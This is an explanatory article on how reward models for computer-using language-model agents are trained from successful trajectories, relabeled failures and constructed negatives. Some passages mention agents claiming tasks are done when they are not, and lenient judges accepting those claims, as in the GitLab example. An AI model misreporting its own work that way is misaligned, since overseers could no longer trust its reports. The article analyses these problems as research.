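# Reward models for language-model agents learned from successful trajectories

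## Why agents are trained with learned judges of success

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out an instruction by operating software one step at a time, such as by browsing websites, editing files or calling other programs. To improve an agent, developers need to know which of its attempts succeeded. Sometimes a short program can check this. Often nobody has written one, or nobody could, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to judge the attempts. The examples of success it learns from usually come from recordings of people or capable agents doing tasks well. Examples of failure are scarcer, and developers often have to construct them.

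### What an agent does and what it leaves behind

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a blue canvas shoe, size 10, under 60 dollars, into the shopping cart of an online store. The agent starts with the instruction and an observation of the screen, which may be a screenshot, the page's text, or both. The language model uses these to produce one action, such as typing a query or clicking a button. Software executes the action, the page changes, and the model receives a new observation. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment built from real desktop applications, this loop runs until the model issues a DONE or FAIL action or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments.

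An agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) defines it as a mapping from the history so far to a probability distribution over the next action. In a language-model agent, the policy is the language model, and training adjusts that model to make some actions more likely and others less likely.

A trajectory is the record of one attempt. It contains the instruction, followed by each observation and action in order. Some formats also include the reasoning the model wrote before each action, as in the trajectories collected in *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) to test automatic judges. Here are two trajectories for the shoe, shortened to their actions and last page.

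| Step | Successful attempt | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "blue canvas shoe" | Search for "blue canvas shoe" |
| 2 | Open a canvas shoe at 45 dollars | Open a canvas shoe at 45 dollars |
| 3 | Choose blue | Choose blue |
| 4 | Choose size 10 | Choose size 9 |
| 5 | Add to cart | Add to cart |
| Last page | Cart holds the blue shoe, size 10 | Cart holds the blue shoe, size 9 |

The attempts differ by one click. In both, the agent may well end by reporting that the shoe is in the cart.

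### What a reward is for

A reward is a numerical score for what the agent did. In *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that learns reward models for agents without human labels, the reward is r = R(x, h), where x is the instruction and h is the history of actions and observations. The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which works without changing the agent. The agent makes N attempts at the task, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

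Reinforcement learning uses the same number to change the policy by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual reward for agents that work through graphical interfaces is sparse: 1 at the end if the task is complete and 0 at every earlier step, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. This reward doesn't show which steps led to success. One common way to address this is to compare whole attempts with each other. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains computer-using agents with group relative policy optimization, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same task. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every step of that attempt.

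If one of four attempts at the shoe task succeeds, the rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become about +1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely. If the reward model also wrongly accepts an attempt that put size 9 in the cart, the rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and training reinforces the click on size 9 as much as the click on size 10.

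### Task checkers, and the tasks that have none

The most direct source of reward is a task checker, a hand-written program that inspects the environment to determine whether a particular task was completed. In the OSWorld benchmark, a checker extracts something from the final state of the machine, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and then tests it, for instance by looking for any remaining Amazon cookies. Some applications are hard to inspect, and the developers needed reverse-engineering tools to read account details from the Thunderbird mail program. The benchmark's 369 tasks required 134 different evaluation functions. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the whole set, including about two hours per task writing and examining the checker.

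Checking is far cheaper for someone who owns the store. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products and tasks much like the one about the shoe, except that they end in a purchase. Each product carries attributes that the agent cannot see, and a formula compares the chosen product with the request:

reward = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (required attributes + required options + 1)

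In the shoe example, canvas counts as the one attribute, and blue and size 10 count as the two options. The successful attempt scores 4/4. The near miss scores 3/4 and fails, because Yao and colleagues count only a full score as success. Any blue canvas shoe that meets the request gets the full score, even if the person who wrote the instruction had a different shoe in mind.

On a real website the developer has no such hidden list, and the site keeps changing. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks on real sites, and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories. Rules that depend on a particular web address fail when the site changes it. Stored answers also go out of date. Wan and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a company's chief executive, where the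 answer changes if the company appoints someone else.

Even on software that stands still, a rule can list only so many acceptable outcomes. No rule covers an instruction to draw a picture. Each application also needs its own parser to read its internal state, and a new version of the application can break that parser. (Where a checker does exist, it can still contradict human reviewers.)

Sun and colleagues point out that a checker inspects a live environment, which a stored trajectory no longer has. This is the worst obstacle to learning from recorded successes. If only screenshots of the shopping trip remain, the checker cannot query the cart.

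Automation has increased the range of tasks that code can check. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write and test inspection code for 33 desktop applications, then generated 1,000 tasks that the code could check. These checkers agreed with human reviewers more closely than a language-model judge did, especially when success depended on application state not visible in screenshots. A checker is therefore probably the better choice for a developer who controls the machine and can inspect the application. However, the pipeline keeps only tasks whose outcome it can inspect, which excludes the drawing, the live store and the old recording.

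### Learning the reward from successes

The learned alternative starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories by a person or a strong agent that developers take to be successful. Leike and colleagues (2018) described learning a reward function that captures *what* to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to work out *how* to achieve it. They had in mind learning the reward function mainly from a user's feedback, but for agents, much of the evidence already exists as recordings. For example, *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 22,625 human-demonstrated tasks from a single public dataset.

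Successes alone do not teach a model to tell success from failure, since a model that approves everything fits them perfectly. Public datasets hold few failures because their makers collected them to train agents on good behaviour. Song and colleagues therefore pair a good recording with a plausible instruction that it does not fulfil, while Chen and colleagues alter the actions in a good trajectory so that it misses its goal. The developer then fits a model that scores the successes above the failures and applies it to new attempts. (Inverse reinforcement learning, an older approach, infers the reward from an expert's behaviour.)

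Even an expert's demonstration can't be assumed to be successful. WebShop's human experts were the best seven of thirteen trained workers, but they fully met the request in only about 60 percent of tasks. Yao and colleagues suspect this was partly because they lacked patience.

Developers could also skip the reward and train the agent to copy the demonstrations. This is simple, and many agents start this way. But one wrong click can lead to a page that no demonstration contains, where the copied behaviour offers little guidance on how to recover. Hu and colleagues cite the standard result that, with an error rate of ε per step, the worst-case loss in performance over H steps can grow as H²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss. A reward model can still grade an attempt that left the demonstrated path and returned, or one that reached the cart by a route no demonstrator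 took.

Chen and colleagues compared training a model to imitate successful trajectories with training a reward model on the same data. They tested both on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the trajectories scored 18.6. A slightly larger agent without this training scored 9.6 alone, 20.0 when a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose among its attempts, and 28.3 when the reward model guided a tree search, which explores alternative actions and backs out of poor ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that a policy is harder to learn than a reward. However, the comparison is uneven because the reward-guided agent could explore up to ten trajectories per task and used a different language model. Without the tree search, its lead was 1.4 points.

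Another shortcut is to prompt a general model to act as judge, with no special training. In the same experiment, a 70-billion-parameter judge of this kind brought the agent's score to 16.0 with best-of-N and 26.5 with tree search, slightly below the scores with the trained reward model, which was about a twentieth of its size. Cost matters as much as accuracy, because training an agent can require millions of judgments. Sun and colleagues found the few dependable general judges too expensive for that, and trained their own reward models, which cost 30 to 60 times less to run. However, small specialized models lack general knowledge. For example, Chen and colleagues' reward model could not grade a task that required knowing whether a dragonfly or a chipmunk lives longer.

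### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A false positive is a failed trajectory that the reward model accepts, such as one that ends with the shoe in size 9. When an instruction contained several conditions, the most common error Chen and colleagues saw was the reward model overlooking one of them. The opposite error is to reject a successful trajectory, for example because the agent found the shoe by browsing categories instead of searching.

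Precision and recall measure the two errors. In an example with 100 attempts at the shoe task, 40 succeed. The reward model accepts 45 attempts, of which 36 succeeded and 9 ended with the wrong size in the cart. Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, here 36 of 45, or 80 percent. Recall is the share of successful trajectories that the model accepted, here 36 of 40, or 90 percent. A model that accepted every attempt would have perfect recall but a precision of 40 percent.

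Precision also depends on the agent. Suppose a weaker agent succeeds in only 20 of 100 attempts, and the same reward model still accepts 90 percent of successes and 15 percent of failures. The model then accepts 18 successes and 12 failures, so its precision drops to 60 percent. Precision measured on one agent's attempts therefore does not apply to another's, which matters when training keeps changing the agent.

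### The premise that judging is easier than doing

Training an agent with a learned judge makes sense only if the judge is easier to get right than the agent. Chen and colleagues say the fundamental premise of their method is that evaluation is easier than generation in most agent applications. Years earlier, Leike and colleagues had listed this as an assumption for "many tasks we want to solve", but noted that when the outcome is only a yes or no, checking the answer may be as hard as finding it.

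The shoe example supports the premise that success is easier to judge than to achieve. Finding the shoe takes a search, some comparison and several correct clicks, while judging the result takes a look at the cart. Longer tasks are harder to judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that a task may be only partly done, that an agent may succeed by an unexpected path, and that the only sign of failure may appear briefly in one screenshot deep in the record. Judges also tend to accept an agent's own claim to have finished. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models and found this leniency throughout. On their hardest trajectories, chosen mostly because human annotators had disagreed about them, even the best judge was right less than 70 percent of the time.

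Another reason for doubt is that a judge has to recognise every valid solution, while an agent needs to find only one. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 language models to write checkers for 222 agent tasks, given only what an agent attempting the task would receive. The checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. In one banking task, the checker rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless look-up. Writing a checker in advance is harder than judging a finished attempt, so these figures do not transfer directly to reward models. However, a model trained on one demonstration per task could still reject valid solutions by mistaking the demonstrator's route for a requirement.

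Evidence from outside agent work is mixed too. *The Future of Facts* (2026), which compares how well language models check and produce factual answers, cites one study that found no advantage for checking on a standard set of factual questions and another in which generation outpaced verification. The premise that checking is easier than producing is best treated as a claim about particular tasks, and it is most plausible where the decisive fact is visible, like the size printed in the cart.

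## Collecting successful trajectories and writing tasks for them afterwards

A reward model needs examples of success, meaning trajectories paired with instructions that they fulfil. Developers either write an instruction first and record someone carrying it out, or record some behaviour first and then write an instruction to fit it. The second method costs far less and can turn a failed attempt into a usable example of success, but it usually relies on a language model to check whether the instruction and the behaviour match.

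### Recordings of people

The 22,625 human demonstrations that Song and colleagues used come from AgentNet, a collection of desktop recordings. To make it, Wang, Wang and colleagues (*OpenCUA*, 2025) recruited more than 600 students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies. Each person installed a tool that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background. They chose their own tasks, using a list of about 200 applications and websites, and submitted each recording with an instruction stating its goal. Software then condensed thousands of mouse movements and key presses into an average of 18.6 steps per task. For each click, it kept a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, since a later one might show the pointer already on the correct button.

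The dataset covers Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. It took six months and about $32,000 to make, or roughly $1.40 per task. Annotation accounted for about $20,000 of this, and most of the rest paid for a language model to write out the reasoning behind each step.

Reviewers graded every task by hand for clarity of the goal, diversity and complexity, but not for whether the last screen fulfilled the instruction. Wang and colleagues also let annotators leave mistakes in, because agents can learn from seeing an error and its correction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, then compared the screens before and after each action and marked wrong or redundant steps so that training would skip them. It also rewrote vague goals and scored how well each trajectory matched its goal. These checks suit their purpose of training a policy, but a reward model needs a guarantee that each recording completed its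 task. Checking for wrong clicks doesn't provide one, since a recording can succeed despite a wrong click or stop one step short without any.

*ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined human and automatic recording across six platforms, including phones and the web. Expert operators carried out about 4,000 tasks. Because purely manual collection is expensive, a program produced another 15,000 trajectories by taking random actions. Liu and colleagues had first let models such as GPT-4o explore, but those runs were too similar. Random trajectories have no goal, so the pipeline cuts them into segments by screen similarity, and language models describe what happens in each segment. Whether a segment counts as a success depends entirely on that description. The quality of the expert runs depends largely on the operators' skill, because the main curation steps are removing duplicates,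 adding annotations and augmenting the data.

### Runs by a strong agent

A capable agent can replace the operator. The developer gives it written tasks and keeps the successful attempts, so the yield depends on how often the agent succeeds. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, had a success rate of 23.7 percent on AndroidWorld, a test on phone applications, and 16.3 percent on WebArena, a test on working websites. More recent agents fail less often. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025) reports 63 percent on OSWorld for an agent built on GPT-5.2.

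The developer still has to separate the successes from the failures. Task checkers do this where they exist, and a model judge usually does it otherwise. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Lite*, provide a common interface to more than 30,000 checkable tasks. With either method, the collection holds only tasks that the agent could already do. Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, estimates that standard training pipelines discard 60 to 75 percent of their trajectories as failures.

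### Hindsight relabeling, from robot arms to instructions

Robotics researchers faced the same waste earlier. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, with a reward that indicated only whether the arm had completed the task. An untrained arm rarely succeeds, so it rarely gets anything to learn from. Their method takes a failed attempt, replaces the intended goal with one that the attempt did reach, and recomputes the reward. If the arm was supposed to push a box to the left corner but left it in the middle of the table, the attempt becomes a successful push to the middle. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, this also produces a kind of curriculum. The first substitute goals are ones that random movement can reach, and they move closer to the real goals as the policy improves.

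In this setting the new label is certain to be right. Let φ(s) be the goal that state s satisfies, such as the position of the box. *GCHR* (2025), a later paper on the same technique, writes the goals available at step t of a trajectory that ends at step T as

{φ(s_t′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}

This set contains only goals that the trajectory reaches at step t or later, so the relabeled attempt always receives its reward.

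Instructions to a language agent don't come with such a function. Ding identifies two extra jobs: working out what a run achieved over many steps, and writing a plain-language request that the run satisfies. Language models do both jobs and can make mistakes in either.

In the near miss from the shoe shop, the agent chose size 9 instead of size 10. If the developer changes the instruction to "put a blue canvas shoe, size 9, under 60 dollars, into the shopping cart", the same five actions become a success. They remain a failure for the original instruction, so one trajectory supplies both a positive and a negative example. The two examples differ only in the shoe size, a distinction the reward model needs to learn.

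In a simulated shop such as WebShop, the developer could use the hidden product list to confirm the new label, because the near miss that scored 3/4 on the old instruction scores 4/4 on the new one. This check isn't available in a live store. The developer also has to remove traces of the old goal. The page text in a WebShop example printed by Chen and colleagues repeats the user's instruction, and an agent that writes out its reasoning may have noted that the user wears size 10. If these traces remain, a trajectory labeled as a success will contradict its new instruction.

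### Rewriting the goal after the attempt

Chen and colleagues based all of ARMAP's training data on this step, mostly using Llama 3 70B, an openly available model.

1. The model sees an observation of the environment and a few examples, and proposes an instruction.
2. An agent tries to carry out the instruction, which produces a trajectory.
3. The model reads the trajectory and rewrites the instruction to match what happened.
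4. The model changes some of the actions so that the new trajectory no longer fulfils the rewritten instruction.

The procedure produced 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. It required little compute, using about 2,700 tokens per WebShop pair and about 600 per ScienceWorld pair.

The accuracy of the training data depends on the third step, since no later step checks the rewritten instruction. The printed prompt for ScienceWorld includes an instruction to add details to the task description, but none to confirm that the trajectory satisfies them. One of the three training examples that Chen and colleagues print appears to be mislabeled. Its instruction is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen, but the trajectory marked as positive ends when the agent has focused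 on the jug. Unless the printed version leaves out the remaining steps, this example trains a reward model to accept a trajectory that completes only the first half of its instruction. Mislabeled data is a plausible cause of the finished reward model's tendency to overlook conditions, though a single example can't show that.

The paper's appendix tests the quality of the data indirectly. Four language models of different sizes each generated a set of ScienceWorld data, and a reward model trained on each set chose among attempts by the same 8-billion-parameter agent, which scored 29.9 without a reward model. The agent scored 35.7 with data from the 70-billion-parameter generator, 34.7 with data from the smallest, which had 3.8 billion parameters, and 32.2 and 33.7 with data from the two in between. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method does not rely heavily on the generator's ability.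 The amount of data mattered somewhat more, since using a fifth of the original pairs lowered the score to 31.4.

This suggests the data is useful, but it is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, because a reward model that had only learned to prefer orderly trajectories over chaotic ones would also help a weak agent. Chen and colleagues report no human audit of the rewritten instructions, so the share of false ones is unknown.

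### Exploring first and finding the task later

ARMAP still starts with a goal, so its agent tends to go where a language model would suggest. OS-Genesis starts without a goal and builds tasks up from single clicks, an approach Sun and colleagues call reverse task synthesis.

First, a rule-based program works through the buttons, menus and fields of phone applications and websites, calling GPT-4o only when it needs text to type. It saves each action with the screens before and after it. In an online shoe shop, such a triple might be a product page, a click on "9", and the same page with size 9 selected. GPT-4o then describes the triple as a low-level instruction, here "select size 9", and proposes a larger task that the step could be part of, such as adding a blue canvas shoe in size 9 to the cart.

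At this point nobody has carried out the larger task. The exploration shows only that one of its steps is possible. GPT-4o therefore attempts the whole task from the new instruction, and this second run becomes the trajectory. It can fail like any other attempt, so OS-Genesis ends with a score. GPT-4o reads the list of steps and the last three screenshots and gives a mark from 1 to 5 for how complete and coherent the attempt was. (Sun and colleagues call this scorer a trajectory reward model, although it is a prompted model judge with no special training.)

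Failed trajectories stay in the training data. The chance of drawing a trajectory is proportional to its score, so one marked 1 still appears a fifth as often as one marked 5. Sun and colleagues keep incomplete attempts because they still contain steps worth imitating. Someone collecting positive examples for a reward model would instead need a cut-off, and would need to know how often trajectories above it had really succeeded. The published check compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on samples of 100 trajectories and found a rank correlation of 0.81 for phones and 0.80 for the web, where 1 would mean the same order. This doesn't give the success rate above a cut-off, because two scorers can agree well on the order and still disagree about which attempts at the top are finished.

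On phones, OS-Genesis instructions average 18 words, close to the 18.7 of human-written ones, while tasks that GPT-4o proposed from an application's opening screen average fewer than 10. In one experiment, agents trained on GPT-4o's trajectories for 500 human-written tasks did worse than agents trained on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. Sun and colleagues suggest that tasks written in advance sometimes don't fit the state of the application. Agents trained on OS-Genesis trajectories still reached only a little over 80 percent of the success rate of agents trained on human trajectories.

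The people in the human dataset wrote varied instructions but carried them out with a narrow set of familiar actions, while the OS-Genesis trajectories varied in both instructions and actions. A reward model trained on many ways to reach a goal should be less likely to treat one of them as required.

### Recovering successes from failed runs

AgentHER uses a four-stage pipeline to relabel the failed runs that other pipelines throw away. Ding deliberately used a weak agent, GPT-3.5, to collect 3,000 failed runs on 612 WebArena tasks, and kept another 200 tasks for testing.

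1. A failure detector assigns each run a type, such as an incomplete result, a missed constraint or a tool error, and decides whether the run contains anything worth saving. It also gives the run a severity weight between 0 and 1, where a low weight means a serious flaw. The pipeline drops runs below 0.3, such as those with invented observations or contradictory reasoning.
2. An extractor lists what the agent achieved and observed, using only facts that appear in the record.
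3. GPT-4o mini turns this list into a new instruction and states its confidence that the run fulfils it. A second model with different training, Qwen2.5-72B, then gives its own verdict. Both confidences must reach 0.5, and the writer gets up to three attempts.
4. The last stage packages the accepted pairs as training data, and uses the severity weight to decide how much each one counts. It also creates preference pairs in which the new instruction beats the original one for the same trajectory.

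Both models are supposed to agree, but if no attempt satisfies both, the published algorithm can still keep an instruction when the writer's own confidence is at least 0.4.

The pipeline accepted 71.5 percent of the failed runs. Three doctoral students then judged whether each trajectory in samples of the accepted pairs was a correct and complete demonstration of its new instruction. They did not see the models' scores or the original instruction. The table shows the share of invalid pairs when Ding removed parts of the pipeline, and the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on the resulting data.

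| Version of the pipeline | Invalid pairs | Success on the 200 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| One judge | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| The same model judging twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Two judges, no severity weighting | 4.3% | 25.0% |
| Full pipeline | 2.9% | 26.5% |

The confidence threshold accounts for most of the improvement. A second judgment also helps, especially when it comes from a different model. The size of the later improvements is less certain, because the 2.9 percent invalid rate comes from 4 of 137 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1 to 7 percent. On ToolBench, a set of tasks that involve calling outside services, Ding reports that 96.0 percent of 132 pairs were valid. No whole number of pairs gives that figure (127 would be 96.2 percent and 126 would be 95.5), so the decimals are not very reliable. The filters also discard valid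 pairs, which made up 39 percent of the rejected WebArena pairs in the sample.

The same agent reached 17.8 percent when it trained only on successful runs, so relabeling added 8.7 points. Across four models and both benchmarks, the gains ranged from 7.6 to 11.4 points. When Ding attached random instructions to the trajectories, the agent still reached 20.4 percent, so some of the benefit seems to come from seeing more examples of how to operate a website, whatever the stated goal.

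Relabeling the 3,000 runs cost 2.98 dollars, or about a seventh of a cent per accepted pair. A task in AgentNet costs around a thousand times more, although the relabeling figure excludes the cost of producing the failed runs. The supply of usable failures also shrinks as the agent improves. When Ding collected new failures from the retrained agents, the share that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5 to 66.0 percent by the third round, because the remaining failures were harder to turn into successes.

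Another way to check a rewritten task is to have the agent attempt it. BREW, a system by Kirtania and colleagues, collects advice for agents from their past runs. When a run fails, a language model reads it and writes a new task that the agent's behaviour would have solved. The agent then attempts this task, and roughly half of the runs that originally failed become passing ones.

If the agent passes the rewritten task on a re-run, the task is feasible and the new trajectory can be kept. A pass doesn't show that the old trajectory completed the task, and a failure may only mean that the agent made a mistake the second time. A benchmark's checker tests for the original goal, so grading the new attempt requires either a new checker or a model judge, and using a model judge brings back the problem that the re-run was meant to solve.

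### How a rewritten instruction can mislead

An instruction can accurately describe a trajectory and still make a poor training example. Here are some instructions a model might write for the attempt that put the size 9 shoe in the cart.

| Rewritten instruction | Does the trajectory fulfil it? | Effect on the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Put a blue canvas shoe, size 9, under 60 dollars, into the cart | Yes | Teaches it to check every condition |
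| Put a shoe into the cart | Yes | Teaches it very little, because most attempts would pass |
| Search for "blue canvas shoe", open the one at 45 dollars, choose blue, then size 9 | Yes | Presents the agent's route as part of the goal |
| Put the cheapest blue canvas shoe in size 9 into the cart | Unknown, because the agent never compared prices | May teach it to accept unsupported claims |

The easiest way for a model to write an instruction that matches the trajectory is to make it vague. AgentHER's prompt guards against this by asking for the same complexity as the original request, but the rewritten instruction still tends to leave out whatever the agent got wrong. In one of Ding's examples, the user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open on Sundays after 9 pm. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu,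 and omits the star and the late hours. This is harmless for training a policy, but a reward model has to learn to check conditions like these. A rewrite that replaces the missed condition, as "size 9" replaces "size 10", is therefore more useful than one that deletes it.

Conversely, a description that records incidental detail, such as a random click, can be accurate and still be something no user would ask for. OS-Genesis reduces this risk by deriving a larger task from the click, but that task then has to be carried out. The larger task is also still a language model's guess about what users would plausibly ask for.

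Even well-written tasks depend on what agents happened to do. Ding's rewritten instructions covered 14 of 18 task groups, compared with 11 for the instructions of the original successful runs. However, they all describe things that a weak agent managed to do, often by accident. A reward model trained on them would have few examples of success on tasks that are hard for the agent, and an improving agent will spend more and more of its time on such tasks.

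The most serious weakness is that a model certifies the label. A reward model trained on such labels will probably inherit the leniency that *OSReward* found in model judges. Using two judges doesn't remove the errors they share, and Ding's first worked example seems to contain one. A user of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, wanted a list of open issues that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, narrowed them to 8 recent ones, and answered that there were 8 open issues and none was stale. The other three were presumably the ones the user wanted. The rewritten instruction asks for all the user's open issues with their labels and dates. The writer and the verifier accepted it with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, apparently because all 11 issues had appeared on a page the agent visited. But the agent's answer counted only 8, and the summary printed in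 the paper lists no labels or dates.

Mistakes like this do little harm when training a policy, because the trajectory still shows a sensible way to open and filter a list of issues. They matter more for a reward model, which learns from them that finding the information is as good as reporting it. Most of the evidence on relabeled data comes from uses where such mistakes matter less. AgentHER and OS-Genesis train policies, BREW builds a store of advice, and only ARMAP trains a reward model. Nobody has yet shown how much label noise a trajectory reward model can tolerate before it starts to accept near misses. Measuring the noise is practical, since each of Ding's annotators needed only about three hours to go through 200 pairs.

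## Constructing failed trajectories to contrast with the successes

A reward model needs failed trajectories as well as successful ones in its training data. Suppose the model outputs the probability p that a trajectory fulfils its instruction. Training typically adds a penalty of −log p for each success and −log(1 − p) for each failure. Without failures, the model can bring its penalty to zero by outputting p = 1 for every trajectory.

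A reward model trained on both successes and failures learns to tell them apart, but it can use any difference to do so. If every failed shopping trip in the data ends on an error page, the model can do this by detecting error pages, and it will then accept a cart containing an item in the wrong size. The choice of failures therefore largely determines what the model learns to check. To obtain failures, developers can edit the actions in a successful trajectory, pair the trajectory with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, or keep an agent's actual failed attempts.

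### Editing the actions

In ARMAP, a language model altered the actions of good trajectories. Other developers use fixed rules. *UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrupts successful phone recordings by stopping them partway, replacing part of them with steps from another task in the same application, or adding needless steps after the task is complete. It also finds hard negatives, which are bad examples that a model mistakes for good ones, by training a first version of the reward model and collecting the wrong actions that it accepts.

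In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) designed their edits to imitate four errors that agents commonly make. They trained a step reward model, so each example is a single proposed action.

- To imitate an agent that misses small changes on the screen, they insert typing before the click that selects the text field, repeat a click, or add useless scrolling.
- To imitate an agent that gets lost, they insert an unexpected screen from a similar-looking trajectory and count every action except "back" as wrong.
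- To imitate bad timing, they cut an unfinished trajectory short and add a "terminate" action, or add steps to a finished one.
- To imitate poor aim, they move a click to another element on the same screen.

These rules produced about 150,000 negatives to set against 160,000 positives. The edits are cheap, and the developer knows exactly where each error is.

However, editing an action in a recording doesn't change the screenshots that follow. If a developer changes "choose size 10" to "choose size 9" in the successful shopping trip, the next screenshot and the cart still show size 10. This doesn't affect a step reward model that scores an action before it happens, but a trajectory reward model also takes the later screenshots as input, so it could learn to detect contradictions between actions and screens instead of wrong sizes. Cutting a recording short avoids the problem because the remaining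 screenshots still match the actions. *SPUR*, a reward model for robots, similarly rewinds videos of successful attempts to simulate failures.

### Changing the instruction

The alternative is to keep the recording but replace its instruction. Song and colleagues used a four-step version of this, which they call adversarial instruction translation, to train ExeVRM. This reward model takes as input a video of an attempt, with one screenshot per agent step.

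1. Take a segment of a successful recording, meaning a short sequence of screens and actions.
2. Show it to a vision-language model, in this case GPT-5.2, and ask for an instruction that would be plausible in the same interface but that the segment does not fulfil.
3. Have the model explain briefly why the segment violates the instruction, and give the step at which the mismatch first becomes evident.
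4. Check the resulting pairs by hand and keep only the good ones.

For the successful shoe purchase, GPT-5.2 might write the instruction "put a blue canvas shoe, size 9, under 60 dollars, into the shopping cart". It would then give the reason the trajectory fails, which is that the agent selected size 10, and identify step 4 as the error. "Adversarial" means only that the pairs are meant to be difficult, as the method doesn't train an opponent. The reason and the step also serve as training labels, so the reward model can learn to locate errors as well as detect them. Asking for a step probably improves the labels, since it is hard to name the step that violates an instruction if none does.

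The resulting dataset, ExeVR-53k, combines these synthesized failures with real ones.

| Source | Trajectories | Who acted | Where the failures come from | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | about 23,000 | People | Changed instructions | 50% |
| ScaleCUA | about 7,000 | Agents, with human evaluation | Changed instructions | 50% |
| OSWorld | about 23,000 | 30 different agents | Real attempts that failed the task checker | 32% |

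If these counts include the synthesized examples, as the total of 53,000 suggests, the dataset has around 15,000 synthesized failures and slightly more real ones. The real failures come from only 361 tasks, with more than 60 attempts per task. The synthesized failures cover thousands of tasks across Windows, macOS, Ubuntu and Android, so they supply most of the variety in user requests.

Song and colleagues report that human reviewers passed all the synthesized negatives in a selected subset. Because the subset wasn't a random sample, this doesn't establish an error rate for the rest. Even a random sample of 100 pairs with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 3 percent, or 450 bad labels among 15,000.

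A recording paired with a changed instruction usually shows somebody competently doing a different task. The reward model can reject many such pairs by checking whether the instruction and the recording are about the same thing, so these pairs provide little training in detecting when an agent attempted the right task but left it unfinished.

### Keeping the failures that agents produce

In a real failed attempt, the screens match the actions, and the errors are ones that agents actually make. *EvoCUA* (2026), which draws on more than a thousand experiments in training computer-using agents, describes successful trajectories as low in noise but limited in new information, and failed ones as noisy but highly informative.

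When no task checker exists, however, the developer needs a judge to produce the data for training another judge. To train the reward models in *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues deliberately over-collected failed runs and kept only examples that passed an agreement filter and a panel of model judges. The filtering also removed runs that failed for trivial reasons outside the agent's control. But judges are most likely to disagree about near misses, so filtering by agreement probably discards some of the most useful failures.

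Many raw failures are too far from success to teach much, so *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) trains a second agent to fail in more instructive ways. It uses environments that give partial scores, such as WebShop, where putting the size 9 shoe in the cart earns 3/4. The method pairs failures that have different scores and trains this "failure agent" to make the higher-scoring one more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. The agent learns to produce attempts that come close to success but still fail, which the paper uses to train a policy. The method requires an environment that can already grade attempts, but a developer could generate near misses in a simulated shop and use them to train a reward model for real shops.

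### Combining real failures with small edits

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) construct failed trajectories using real failures and two kinds of edits. Their dataset, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories by agents that call software tools. Each pair contains a better and a worse response to the same request. The dataset is mainly for testing judges, but they also propose using the same method to produce training data.

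Several language models first attempt each task, which yields good attempts and natural mistakes. Rule-based edits then add failures from fixed templates. A template might drop or swap a constraint such as the budget, introduce an arithmetic mistake, replace an item with a similar one, repeat a failed call unchanged, or make the agent claim a result from a tool it never called.

For the minimal edits, a language model takes one of the best trajectories and adds a single flaw to the text the user sees. It has to keep the style similar and leave the recorded tool calls and their outputs unchanged. For example, if the user asks for a shoe in size 9 and later corrects this to size 10, the edited answer might still recommend size 9, although the agent looked up size 10. The edited trajectories are hard to tell from good ones, but they only cover mistakes in what the agent tells the user, so examples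 of mistaken actions have to come from the rules and the natural attempts.

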